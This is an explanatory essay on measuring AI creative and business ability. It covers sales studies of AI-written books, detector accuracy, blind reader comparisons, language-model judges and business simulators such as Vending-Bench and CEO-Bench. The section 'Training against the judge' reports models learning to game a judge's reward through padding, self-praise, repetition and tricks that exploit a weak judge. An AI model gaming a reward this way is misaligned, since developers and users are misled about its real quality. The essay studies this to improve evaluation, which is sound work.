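The 89% therefore mostly reflects differences between authors rather than AI's writing ability. The 35% is closer to the effect of the AI itself, but it is still imperfect because a novelist might write the main series by hand and use AI for quick side projects that would have sold worse anyway. The gap between the same author's AI and non-AI books also shrank over time. Authors' previous experience with AI books didn't explain this, which suggests that the models had improved.

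Reimers and Waldfogel found that books without AI text were as popular in 2025 as before, and that established authors were publishing more, while Chakrabarty and colleagues found that human authors' revenue was falling. Both findings can be true, since Reimers and Waldfogel counted ratings across every category, and Chakrabarty and colleagues measured revenue in crowded fiction genres.

### The nth-best book

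Adding many weak books lowers average quality, but readers choose which books to buy, so Reimers and Waldfogel also compared books that held the same position in different months. If 1,000 books come out in one month and 2,000 in another, with the same mix of good and bad, the hundredth-best book is in the top 10% of the smaller month but the top 5% of the larger one. It should therefore be better in the larger month. If the extra books are worse on average, the hundredth-best book in the larger month could be better or worse than its counterpart in the smaller one.

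The paper illustrates this with 200,000 books whose quality follows a standard bell curve, followed by a million books whose average is half a standard deviation lower. The two groups are equally good at about the 740th place. In the larger group, books ranked above that are slightly worse, and books ranked below it are better. The paper's chart shows an improvement at the 200th place, but the exact values there fall from 3.09 standard deviations to 3.04. More attempts can therefore produce many more good books without improving the best one.

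The Amazon data show something similar. In categories where the number of releases grew faster, the researchers detected no increase in the popularity of each month's top 200 books. Below the top 200, popularity at a given rank rose with the number of releases, especially below rank 600. AI has evidently added many moderately successful books.

This is weaker evidence about bestsellers than it seems. The top 200 books in each of the study's 30 categories add up to as many as 6,000 books a month, while only about 500 books a year become *New York Times* bestsellers. A few extra bestsellers would not show up among so many books.

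### Quality per book and number of attempts

Counting hits mixes up how good a writer is with how much the writer publishes. The expected number of hits is

hits = n × p

where n is the number of books and p is the chance that any one of them becomes a hit. A weaker writer can have more hits if the difference in n is larger than the difference in p.

Suppose a stronger writer produces 1,000 books and a weaker one produces 100,000. Sales per book follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with the same spread for both writers, but the weaker writer's average is one standard deviation lower. The table shows how many hits each can expect, depending on how far above the stronger writer's average a book's sales must be to count as a hit.

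| Required level | Stronger writer, 1,000 books | Weaker writer, 100,000 books |
|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 23 | 135 |
| 3 standard deviations | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| 4 standard deviations | 0.032 | 0.029 |

At three standard deviations, one in 740 of the stronger writer's books is a hit, compared with one in about 31,600 of the weaker writer's. Each of the weaker writer's books is 43 times less likely to be a hit, but the weaker writer publishes a hundred times as many and so has more than twice as many hits. At four standard deviations, each of the stronger writer's books is about 110 times more likely to be a hit, so the weaker writer has slightly fewer hits overall. Volume helps most with modest successes, which fits what Reimers and Waldfogel found. The example assumes that the weaker writer's 100,000 books don't compete with one another for readers, but in practice they would.

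Some authors seem to rely on volume. Chakrabarty and colleagues mention one, known as Coral Hart, who reportedly released more than 200 romance novels under 21 pen names in a year and sold roughly 50,000 copies, or about 250 per book. The most successful AI-heavy title in the study outsold all of Hart's books combined. But most authors who tried AI did not speed up. Of 824 authors who published an AI-heavy book, 311 released more books per month afterwards. Among the 385 who published further AI-heavy books, 287 sped up.

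To estimate p, an evaluator has to count every attempt, but many never appear in market data. Somebody who generates fifty novels and publishes the best one has made fifty attempts, but only one appears on Amazon. Human writers abandon drafts too, but surely at a lower rate, because a draft takes them months. An author may also use several pen names, so the number of books under any one name can understate the author's output.

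A book in which a detector finds a good deal of AI text can sell tens of thousands of copies, and the rising share of sales makes it unlikely that the top title was a fluke. But this doesn't show that an AI can achieve such sales alone. A person may have chosen the premise, discarded weak chapters, commissioned the cover and paid for advertising, all of which affect sales. The sales therefore reflect the combined work of a person and a model, and since authors don't report which model they used or how, nobody can credit the result to a particular system.

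### Who wrote it?

Both studies depend on Pangram's accuracy. In an evaluation on 566,745 texts from 15 domains, the version that Chakrabarty and colleagues used wrongly flagged 0.04% of human texts and missed 0.14% of AI texts. Very few authors could have used a language model before 2022, and Pangram flagged almost none of the Amazon books from those years, which suggests that false alarms are rare in that data too.

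If the 0.04% error rate applies to each passage, a 200-passage novel written entirely by a human has about an 8% chance of at least one false flag, so some books in the "up to 25%" group may contain no AI text. Such a novel would need fifty false flags to reach 25%, which is practically impossible if the errors are independent. They may not be, because all the passages share one writer's style, and a style that causes one false flag may cause many.

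Missed AI text is probably the bigger problem. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment on literary prose in which leading detectors caught 97% of the text from models that were only prompted, but only 3% of the text from a model trained further on a particular author's books. The detector in the Amazon study is newer and may do better. But if the most skilled users of AI escape detection, their books are counted as human-written, and AI-heavy books look less successful than they are. The previews that Reimers and Waldfogel use also cover only a book's opening, which an author may have written or revised with more care than the rest.

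Individual cases are harder still to judge. Chakrabarty and colleagues recount that Hachette cancelled the horror novel *Shy Girl* in 2026 after an outside analysis concluded that most of the text came from AI. Its author has denied writing it with AI. Another novel, *Daggermouth*, is also under suspicion, and its author denies using AI too. Low average error rates can't settle such disputes. More than 3.5 million self-published titles came out in the United States in 2025, and if humans had written all of them, a detector that made one mistake in 2,500 books would still have wrongly flagged about 1,400.

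Even a correct detection wouldn't show who used the AI or what for. Pangram could flag a book that a writer generated from a one-line idea, or a human draft that an editor put through a chatbot to smooth the sentences, but only the first would be an AI writing a novel. *Shy Girl* is therefore almost unusable as evidence of AI ability. Outsiders can't tell whether an AI wrote fiction good enough for a major publisher to take on, or the author wrote the book and the analysis was wrong.

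### What readers suspect

Readers' suspicions are a poor substitute for a detector. Between late February and early March 2026, Dibia collected 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers, all non-fiction or practical books. A language model then scored how strongly each review suggested that AI had written the book, and a person's scores for 50 of the reviews agreed closely with the model's. Of the 863 reviews, 38 (4.4%) raised this suspicion. The rate was 35.1% for books about generative AI and below 6% in each of the other seven categories, which included gardening and American history.

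Some of these readers had good evidence, such as an author who didn't seem to exist or pictures with the typical flaws of AI images. Others used "AI" as an insult. Two reviews accused books from 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. Of the 36 accusations Dibia could classify, seven gave no evidence.

When reviewers complained strongly about shallow content, they also blamed AI in 13.0% of reviews of books about AI, compared with 4.4% of reviews of books on nontechnical subjects. The difference isn't necessarily prejudice, since books about AI may contain more AI-written text. Still, a human author who writes a shallow book is more likely to be accused of using AI if the book is about AI.

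Suspicion of AI authorship doesn't seem to have hurt these books much. The suspected books had a median position of 5.5 on their bestseller lists, compared with 7.0 for the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. The most-accused book averaged 4.1 stars from 4,603 customers, even though half of its most prominent critical reviews said that AI had written it. But the study included only bestsellers, so it would have missed any books that suspicion kept off the lists.

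## Fiction judged blind, without waiting for sales

Sales can't show how well an AI writes on its own, because they also depend on human editing and marketing. A blind comparison removes most of these influences. Readers choose the better of two short texts without knowing who or what wrote them. Results arrive within days, but they are only an early measure of how a book would sell.

### From choices to scores

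Evaluators usually turn such choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each text i has a strength aᵢ, and the probability that a reader prefers text i to text j is

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(aᵢ − aⱼ)))

Equal strengths give 50%, and a lead of 1 gives 73%. Chess Elo ratings use the same formula on a different scale, where a lead of 1 corresponds to about 174 points.

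Suppose 100 readers compare story A with story B, and 60 prefer A. The odds are 60/40, or 1.5, and the natural logarithm of 1.5 is 0.41, so A leads B by 0.41. Another 100 readers compare B with C, and 70 prefer B, so B leads C by 0.85. A should then lead C by about 1.25 and beat it 78% of the time, although nobody has compared the two. This saves a lot of reading, since 50 stories form 1,225 pairs and the evaluator needs only some of them.

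The prediction would fail if 100 readers compared A with C and only 55 preferred A, because no set of strengths would fit all three results. The strengths that fit best would have A beating B 52% of the time, B beating C 62% and A beating C 63%. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between the predicted 78% and the observed 55%. More probably, readers value several things in a story, such as humour and suspense, and weigh them differently depending on what the other story offers, which a single number per story can't represent.

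Remeli and Hardt (2026) found in *Correct Looks Better* that when questions have correct answers, rankings of AI models from pairwise comparisons agree strongly with rankings by accuracy. Fiction has no accuracy score to check against, so this finding only indirectly supports using pairwise comparisons on stories.

### Trained writers against prompted and fine-tuned models

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon paid 28 writers from leading American master's programmes in creative writing $75 per excerpt. Each excerpt imitated one of 50 award-winning authors, such as Han Kang or Salman Rushdie, in up to 450 words. The instructions included 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style, and a detailed account of what should happen in the excerpt. Three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro)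 received the same instructions.

For each of 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o, training it further on that author's complete works. They cut the books into passages of 250 to 650 words, had GPT-4o describe the events in each passage, and trained the model to write the passage from the description. They left the passages that the contestants had to imitate out of the training data.

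The same 28 writers then served as expert judges, though never of their own work, alongside 516 college-educated general readers. Three experts and about 20 general readers judged each pair, choosing either the better-written excerpt or the one closer to the author's style. They made 10,920 judgments in total. The table shows how often each group chose the AI's excerpt.

| Judges and question | Prompted AI | Fine-tuned AI |
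|---|---|---|
| Experts, quality | 27% | 58% |
| Experts, style | 29% | 74% |
| General readers, quality | 57% | 70% |
| General readers, style | 51% | 80% |

The paper gives the percentages for fine-tuned text directly, and those for prompted text follow from its odds ratios. Reading the odds ratios as ratios of votes makes the differences look larger than they are. General readers judging the quality of fine-tuned text preferred the AI by about seven votes to three, but the odds ratio is 5.42 because it divides the AI's odds of winning (0.70/0.30) by the human's (0.30/0.70).

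Fine-tuning therefore shifted experts from a clear preference for human writing to a modest preference for AI. Clichés seem to be part of the reason. Experts were less likely to choose a prompted excerpt if the detector Pangram rated it as more typical of AI, and the density of clichés accounted for 16.4% of that effect. After fine-tuning, clichés accounted for almost none of it. General readers had not penalised typical AI text even before fine-tuning. They may put more weight on ease of reading. In *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, participants found the human text more readable than its AI counterpart in only about 30% of pairs.

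The contest favoured the fine-tuned models in one respect, because few writers train by imitating one novelist thousands of times. It also tested prose rather than invention, since the instructions supplied the events. Each fine-tuned model wrote only one excerpt, which judges compared with three human ones. AI won most of the quality votes for 28 of the 30 authors, but each author's result depends on a single AI text.

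Imitators are also a weaker standard than the authors they imitate. Literary Hub's *Vauhini Vara and Karan Mahajan* describes another trial, in which Chakrabarty showed creative writing students AI imitations of writers such as Junot Díaz and Sigrid Nunez. The students preferred the imitations to the writers' own work or could not tell them apart.

### Tests with newer models

In March 2026 the *New York Times* published a quiz with five pairs of short passages. In each pair, a published author such as Cormac McCarthy or Ursula K. Le Guin wrote one passage, and Claude Opus 4.5, a much newer model than those in the imitation contest, wrote the other. According to SmarterX's *54% of Readers Preferred the Machine*, more than 86,000 people took part and 54% preferred the AI passages.

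The number of readers makes this result look more precise than it is, because there were only five pairs and different pairs would have given a different result. If the AI's share of the vote typically varies by ten percentage points from pair to pair, an average over five pairs has a standard error of about 4.5 points, however many people vote. So 54% is compatible with no general preference. The choice of passages also matters. The blog post *AI or Humans?* (2026) points out that Claude also selected the human passages, and that not all of them are especially good.

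The fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence ran a similar test in 2025 with eight stories of about 350 words. The contributing novelists, including Lawrence and Robin Hobb, had sold around 15 million books between them. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* reports that readers preferred the AI stories and could not reliably tell which were which. But fame in long fiction may be a poor guide to skill at 350 words, and the number of stories was again very small.

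### When readers disagree

Researchers often measure agreement between judges with kappa:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of cases in which two judges make the same choice, and Pₑ is the share expected by chance. κ is 1 when the judges always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than expected by chance.

General readers in the imitation contest chose the fine-tuned AI's excerpt for quality 70% of the time. Two people choosing at random with those odds would agree on 58% of pairs (0.7² + 0.3²). Chakrabarty and colleagues report a κ of 0.12, which means two readers actually agreed on about 63%. Experts chose the AI only 58% of the time, but their κ was 0.67, or about 84% agreement. They evidently agreed that the AI had clearly won some pairs and clearly lost others, which the 58% average doesn't show.

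With the prompted models, κ for quality was 0.41 among experts and 0.08 among general readers. Despite this low agreement, the average judgment of many general readers can be almost as consistent as that of a few experts. For a choice between two options, κ is close to the reliability r of one judge, so the Spearman-Brown formula applies. Three experts with r = 0.41 give an average with a reliability of 0.68, and 19 general readers with r = 0.08 reach 0.62.

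Disagreement can come from noise, such as inattention or a random choice between two similar texts, or from a real difference in taste. Some of it here must be taste, because experts chose the prompted AI's writing 27% of the time and general readers chose it 57% of the time. Noise would pull both groups towards 50%, but it could not put them on opposite sides of it.

Within one group, an evaluator can separate differences in taste from noise by showing readers the same pair again a few weeks later. Suppose two different readers agree only 55% of the time. If each reader repeats their own choice 90% of the time, most of the disagreement is taste. If they repeat it only 55% of the time, most of it is noise. Adding readers would reduce the noise, but when tastes differ, it would be more informative to report separate scores for groups such as romance readers and horror readers.

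### Liked by everyone or loved by a few

Even a perfectly measured average rating can fail to identify a hit. Suppose 100,000 people read samples of two novels. Everyone gives the first novel 6 out of 10, and 1,000 of them buy it. The second gets 10 from 5,000 readers, 3,000 of whom buy it, and 4 from everyone else, none of whom do. The second novel sells three times as many copies, although its average rating is only 4.3.

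| | Mild novel | Divisive novel |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 6.0 | 4.3 |
| Wins in blind comparison | 95% | 5% |
| Copies sold | 1,000 | 3,000 |

The mild novel leads by 2.9 on the Bradley-Terry scale, a very large margin, but sells a third as many copies as the divisive one. Recommendations could widen the sales gap. If every two buyers of the divisive novel bring in one more on average, and the new buyers do the same, its sales reach 6,000. If every ten buyers of the mild novel bring in only one more, its sales reach about 1,100.

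The result depends on how many lukewarm readers buy. If more than 3% of them bought the mild novel, it would outsell the other before any recommendations. An evaluator interested in bestsellers should therefore record how many readers give the top mark, and ideally whether they would give up anything to keep reading. In an experiment with an AI-generated story, Abel and Johnson measured how much of their pay participants would give up, and how much dull transcription work they would do, to read the ending after the first half.

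Blind tests of single stories also fail to show how similar AI stories are to one another. *StoryScope* (2026) compared stories by humans and five AI models, all written for the same 10,272 prompts, on 304 narrative features. The five models' stories formed a tight cluster, well apart from the human ones, and could still be distinguished from them after the researchers edited the style. On average, human stories also had rarer combinations of features. A reader can't notice the similarity from one AI story, but someone reading a whole genre might. If hits come disproportionately from unusual books, an AI that wins most blind comparisons could still produce fewer hits than human writers.

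### Excerpts and whole books

Chakrabarty and colleagues defend their 450-word limit by arguing that an excerpt isolates the voice and quality a writer must sustain throughout a longer work. They also thought the models of the time couldn't keep a long narrative coherent without help, but expected that to change. The first argument is reasonable for prose style, but it doesn't cover plot, pacing or character development, which an excerpt barely tests.

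Small faults also add up over a book. Suppose each 450-word passage has a 1% chance of containing a contradiction that readers notice. A blind test of excerpts would rarely reveal this, but a 90,000-word novel has 200 such passages and an 87% chance of at least one contradiction. Surge AI, which sells human evaluations of AI, gives the example of a character who sits down in a diner booth and later falls out of a chair. It argues that people who vote after a few seconds miss such errors and reward impressive prose. Surge AI has a commercial interest in slower expert judging, but its argument is plausible.

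Lawrence (2025) believes that human authors would have won outright if his readers had compared 20,000-word novellas. He couldn't test this because he couldn't persuade enough people to read eight novellas, or busy novelists to write them. His prediction is an informed opinion about the models of 2025, and newer models may do better.

An evaluator could test long fiction more cheaply by publishing it in instalments and counting how many readers continue. If 90% of readers continue after each chapter, 35% are left after ten chapters. If 80% continue, 11% are left. A modest difference per chapter becomes large over a book, and readers don't have to finish a novel they dislike. The evaluator would need to offer human and AI serials free, under similar titles and without authors' names, so that only the text differed.

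### Language models as judges

Human readers are slow and expensive, so many benchmarks use a model as the judge. Some judges are general-purpose models given instructions, and others are trained on human preferences. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds using stories from a Reddit forum where people write fiction in response to prompts and vote for the stories they like.

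They built 43,827 pairs of stories for training and 2,480 newer pairs for testing. In each pair, the preferred story had clearly more votes even though its author had posted it later, so extra time on the site could not explain its lead. Their trained judge gives each story a score, and the training minimises

loss = −log P(preferred story beats the other)

where P is the Bradley-Terry probability from the two scores. If the judge scores the preferred story one point higher, P is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If it scores that story one point lower, P is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. Training adjusts the model until the average loss is low.

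The researchers gave the general-purpose judges instructions with criteria such as imagery and tension, and asked for a short explanation followed by a verdict. They ran every pair twice, reversing the order the second time, because such judges can favour a story for its position. The best of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the Reddit vote 73% of the time, compared with 56–60% for small models. The best of the trained judges reached 78%. Training a judge to explain its reasoning first lowered its accuracy to 72%.

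It isn't clear how far 78% is from the highest possible score. Reddit users can often see how earlier readers voted, so some stories probably won through the same cumulative advantage as songs in the artificial music markets. Even a perfect judge of stories would disagree with some of those results.

The judges did much worse at comparing AI stories with each other, which is what a benchmark of AI writing requires. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and used the trained judge to select the best and worst for each prompt. Human readers preferred the story rated best 57% of the time and the one rated worst 41%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance. Picking the best and worst of 64 stories should have been easy if the judge's ratings matched human taste. Perhaps the stories were too similar to rank reliably.

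EQ-Bench, a widely used set of tests, also relies on a model judge. In its creative writing test, as LLM Stats' *Creative Writing v3* describes it, each model writes three responses to each of 32 prompts. The judge scores the responses against a list of criteria and compares them in pairs to produce an Elo rating. EQ-Bench has a separate test for longer writing. An Elo lead on such a test shows that the judge prefers one model's stories, but how far readers share that preference must be checked separately.

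Length is the best-documented bias. In the raw Reddit data, the preferred story was the longer one in 65% of pairs. When Fein and colleagues trained a judge without correcting for this, it strongly favoured longer stories, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. A statistical correction is another option. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a general ranking of language models that adds controls for length and formatting to the Bradley-Terry model. For length, the simplest version is

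P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(aᵢ − aⱼ + b × dᵢⱼ)))

where dᵢⱼ is the difference in length and b, which the evaluator estimates from the data, is the advantage that each extra word gives. This works well for factual answers, where padding adds nothing. In fiction it may remove too much, because a story can be better for being longer, and style is part of what the judges are supposed to assess.

An AI judge may also favour its own output or that of closely related models, because they were trained towards similar ideas of good prose. Using judges from several developers reduces this problem, but those judges may still share preferences that differ from readers'.

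### Training against the judge

When a developer uses a judge's scores as a reward in training, the model learns whatever raises the score, which may not be better writing. In *Writing-Zero* (2025), a model trained against an ordinary scoring judge wrote responses 50% longer than those of a model that had only learned from examples, with more than three times as much unnecessary self-explanation and self-praise. With a judge that compared responses in pairs, the length hardly grew and the self-explanation fell by more than half.

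*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) found similar problems when a small model learned from its own grading. The model's repetition score rose from 11.5 to 13.6, and meaningless strings of symbols appeared in the middle of its stories. A method that introduced the grading criteria gradually and compared stories in pairs lowered the repetition score to 7.5.

Fixing one fault can also create another. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) trained models to write conversation, using a small judge that rewarded long monologues and repetition of earlier lines. Adding a reward based on length led to other tricks. The same tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger judge not used in training.

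A high score from a judge is therefore weak evidence that a model writes well if the model learned from that judge or from one with similar preferences. An evaluator needs new human readers to find out whether the stories have improved. Because benchmark builders often can't tell what a developer trained on, they have reason to repeat the human check for each new generation of models.

### What an "AI" label changes

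Blind tests hide information that real buyers may have. Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans measured the effect of such information in 16 experiments with 27,491 people between March 2023 and June 2024. Participants read the same text but were told different things about who wrote it. Disclosing AI use lowered ratings by an average of 6.2%, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the drop was as large when participants believed that a person had used AI as a tool. Giving the AI a human name or praising its abilities didn't reliably help. The researchers' best explanation was that readers considered the work less authentic.

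*Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) found that the label had no reliable effect on ratings in an experiment with 254 people and two stories of about 200 words. On a seven-point scale, the average rating was 4.72 with a human label and 4.52 with an AI label. The drop of about 4% is close to the larger study's, so the two studies don't really conflict, but the sample was too small to distinguish it from chance. The label had a much clearer effect on perceived effort, as participants guessed that the human author had spent 148 minutes on the story and the AI six.

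A 6.2% drop in ratings could matter because preferences in blind tests are often small too. Given the average and spread of ratings in Todasco and Cesare's experiment, the drop is about a fifth of a standard deviation. If readers' opinions follow bell curves, a penalty of that size would reduce the fine-tuned AI's share of quality votes from 58% to about 52% among experts, and from 70% to about 65% among general readers. This estimate is rough because it combines different texts and readers, but it suggests that labels could matter most when the vote is close.

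*Bot or not*, a study of 1,498 readers, tested the effects of both the text and the author label. Readers rated an AI-generated story as better and more absorbing than a human one, and rated either story higher when told that a human had written it. The highest ratings went to AI stories falsely labeled as human, according to The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026). An evaluator measuring writing ability should therefore hide who wrote each story, but a publisher predicting sales should show readers the author information that will appear on the cover.

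### A prize for an AI-assisted memoir

Prizes provide judgments of whole books from careful readers. In *Confessions of an award-winning AI memoirist*, Stoffel (2026) reports that a memoir he wrote with AI won a 2026 Benjamin Franklin Award from the Independent Book Publishers Association (IBPA). He says three judges read the finished book, including its disclosure of AI use. He also reports that the book scored 9.5 out of 10 in the BookLife Prize and drew many reviews from readers who felt scammed.

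The judges knew Stoffel had used AI, which makes the award more impressive in one way, since an AI label usually lowers ratings. But the disclosure may also have helped, because a jury could reward the idea as well as the prose. Stoffel's book opens with a promise to "lie, cheat, and steal", and writing it with a machine fits that joke.

The award can't show how much the AI contributed. Stoffel, who is dyslexic, describes using it as a copy editor, brainstorming partner and test reader, and says that the stories about his life are true. It would help to compare the book with his own unaided draft and with a version by another writer using the same tools. The number of AI-assisted books that entered and won nothing is also unknown.

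A small jury can still be informative about the book itself. If three judges agree as well as the experts who judged the prompted excerpts, their combined reliability is 0.68. In a field of 30 books, the best estimate then places the winner's quality at about the top 5% of entries. If the judges agree only as well as the general readers did, the estimate falls to about the top 18%. Both estimates assume that the jury's taste is the right standard, but the angry reviews suggest that buyers may have a different one.

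When a prize prohibits AI, the jury can't tell from the text whether an entrant followed the rules. Bransford, who blogs about publishing, describes a short-story prize whose winners were widely accused of using AI. An independent review that included their drafts cleared them. He concludes that juries should judge quality regardless of the tools the writer used. That would be enough to choose a good story, but an evaluator who wants to credit a result to an AI needs the drafts, the instructions to the model and a record of every human edit.

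## Simulated companies

Readers can judge a story within days, but judging how well someone has run a company may take years. A founder who raises prices in spring may notice only in autumn that customers are leaving, and can't go back to see what the old prices would have earned. In a simulated company, a computer program plays the customers, suppliers and competitors. A year of trading takes hours, and an evaluator can restart the same company as often as the budget allows. The score is an amount of money, so it doesn't require a jury to agree.

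### One vending machine, one year

Andon Labs tests how AI agents run businesses. In its best-known simulator, *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine in San Francisco for one simulated year. The agent finds wholesalers, orders from them by email, moves goods from storage to the machine and sets the prices. Sales depend on price, weather, season and day of the week. The location costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. Only the final bank balance counts, so unsold stock is worth nothing.

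Andon Labs made the suppliers difficult after its experience with real vending machines. Some quote unreasonable prices or try to switch the goods after agreeing to a deal, and even the honest ones charge as much as they can. Deliveries arrive late, trusted suppliers go out of business, and customers demand refunds. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, so the agent has to keep track of what it agreed with whom months earlier.

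The table combines leaderboard results, averaged over five runs per model, with results from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), averaged over six.

| Model | Multiple of starting money | Average final balance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 31 | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 29 | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22 | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22 | $10,937 |
| Grok 4.7 | 21 | $10,537 |
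| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 | $9,235 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 11 | $5,422 |

Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, placed only 12th, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

Epoch AI gives roughly $63,000 as the result of a strong human strategy, about four times GPT-6 Astra's score. The figure is Andon Labs' estimate, based on a good strategy making $206 a day for 302 days. It isn't a human baseline, because it doesn't come from people playing the game. Andon Labs also designed the simulator, so it may know things about the market that a human newcomer would have to find out.

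Some of the gaps between models are too small to be meaningful. The averages for Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 differ by only $245, while Andon Labs gives margins of ± $2,094 and ± $1,181 respectively. GPT-6 Astra's lead of $4,333 over Opus 5 is more convincing, at about 1.8 standard errors if the margins are standard errors, and about 4 if they are standard deviations between runs.

More runs would settle such cases, but a simulated year costs $810 in fees with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. If a model's results typically vary by $1,500 from run to run, confirming the $1,087 difference between these two would take about 30 runs of each. Those runs would cost about $27,000 in total, still far less than founding 60 real companies.

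Vending-Bench Arena adds competition by having several agents run machines at the same location. They can email each other, trade and start price wars, but each has its own score. GPT-6 Sol, Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 played four games, and Sol won three of them with an average of $10,530. The other two averaged $8,094 and $7,930. If the three were equally good, one of them would still win at least three of the four games a third of the time. Sol was also well ahead when playing alone, which is stronger evidence that it is better.

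An evaluator can rerun the Arena with the same agents as often as they like, which isn't possible with real firms. But an agent's score depends on its opponents, so Sol's $10,530 against these two is weak evidence of what it would earn against others.

### How a decision becomes cash

A good decision usually shows results within days in a vending machine business but may take months to do so in a software company. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) is a simulator built around that longer delay. An agent runs NovaMind, a fictional company that sells software by subscription, for 500 days. It starts with $1 million and no customers, and its score is the cash it has at the end. If cash falls below zero, the company is bankrupt and the run ends. The agent has 34 tools for tasks such as setting prices, buying advertising, funding research and negotiating with large customers, and it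 can combine them in its own programs. The market consists of 26 customer groups, some of which the agent must pay to discover.

The agent's choice of advertising determines how many people consider the product. For each customer group, the expected number of prospects on a given day is

prospects = R × D × E × (ad spending × yield, summed over channels, + referrals)

R is the company's reputation in the group, and D is the share of the group still available. E combines the season, the economy, temporary surges in demand and the group's reaction to the company's posts on a simulated social network. Each advertising channel has its own yield, or prospects per dollar, for each group. The simulator draws the actual number of prospects at random, so when 100 are expected, the result is usually between 90 and 110.

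Price determines how many prospects become customers. Every simulated person has a private budget and a private curve that gives the lowest quality they will accept at each price. People subscribe if the price is within their budget and the product seems good enough for that price. They check again on each monthly billing day and cancel if no plan meets both conditions.

An agent in CEO-Bench pays for advertising at once, sees sign-ups soon afterwards, and learns the renewal rate a month or more later. As an invented example, suppose it spends $1,000 on advertising and gets 100 prospects, 40 of whom accept a price of $25 a month. If each subscriber costs $5 a month to serve, their first payments leave $800, which is $200 less than the advertising cost. If 80% of subscribers renew each month, the group will eventually bring in $4,000 after serving costs (800 / 0.2). At $35 a month, perhaps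 only 30 people accept, but their first payments leave $900, so the higher price looks better at first. If it also lowers the renewal rate to 60%, the eventual total is only $2,250 (900 / 0.4).

By then the market may have changed. Customers who cancel damage the company's reputation, so all later advertising brings in fewer prospects. Competitors periodically raise the quality that customers expect. They also copy part of the agent's general improvements, but are slower to copy improvements aimed at one customer group. Spending more on quality has diminishing returns. Doubling development spending for one group from $5,000 to $10,000 a day speeds up its progress by only 59%.

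The agent can't see satisfaction, budgets or quality curves, so it has to infer them from cancellations, support tickets and complaints on the social network. In its best run, Claude Opus 4.8 grouped subscribers by how long they had stayed, calculated each group's cancellation rate, and used those rates to forecast the following week's income.

CEO-Bench represents product quality as a single number because Chen and colleagues found no reliable way to evaluate an idea for a different product. They also left out fundraising, security and legal compliance. CEO-Bench therefore tests how well an agent manages a company with an existing product, but not whether it can invent something people want, which is perhaps the rarer skill.

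### The best of three runs

Chen and colleagues ran each of 16 models three times and ranked the models by their best run. The table shows seven of them. The last column averages each model's three runs, counting a bankruptcy as zero. It gives a range where more than one run survived, because the runs other than the best could have ended anywhere between zero and the best result.

| Model | Bankrupt runs | Best final cash | Average of three runs |
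|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 of 3 | $12.63M | $4.2M–8.4M |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 of 3 | $11.31M | $3.8M |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 of 3 | $2.40M | $0.8M–1.6M |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0 of 3 | $0.37M | $0.12M–0.37M |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 of 3 | $0.08M | $0.03M–0.08M |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0 of 3 | $0.04M | $0.01M–0.04M |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 3 | $0.03M | $0.01M |

Only the first three ever finished with more than their starting $1 million. Across all 16 models, 25 of the 48 runs ended in bankruptcy.

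The best of several runs is usually better than a typical run, even if skill never changes. For three results from a bell curve, the expected maximum is

average + 3 / (2√π) × standard deviation ≈ average + 0.85 × standard deviation

The bonus grows with the spread, so this kind of ranking favours erratic models. Suppose one model averages $5 million with a standard deviation of $1 million, and another averages $4 million with a standard deviation of $3 million. The expected best run is $5.85 million for the first and $6.54 million for the second, so the model with the lower average would probably rank higher.

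Results in CEO-Bench don't follow a bell curve, because many runs end at zero and a few end in the millions. Reporting only the best run can therefore inflate a score more than it would if they did. GPT-5.6 Sol's best run is three times its average because its other two companies went bankrupt around day 190. A model that succeeds in a third of its runs has a 70% chance of at least one success in three attempts.

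Ranking the models by bankruptcies instead would put Qwen 3.7 Max, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6 in joint first place, ahead of Sol, because they never went bankrupt. Yet each of them lost more than 60% of its money in every run. An investor who put $1 million into each of Sol's three companies would have ended up with $11.3 million in total, but would have lost money with any of the other three models. The average is the better measure for such an investor, and it leaves the order of the top three models unchanged. A founder with only one company might reasonably care more about the risk of bankruptcy.

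Three runs are also too few to measure that risk. A model with no bankruptcies in three runs could still have a true bankruptcy rate as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. All the runs used seed 42, which fixes the simulator's random events. Repeating them shows how much a model's own choices vary, but not how the model would do if the economy changed or competitors acted at other times.

### A program with fixed prices

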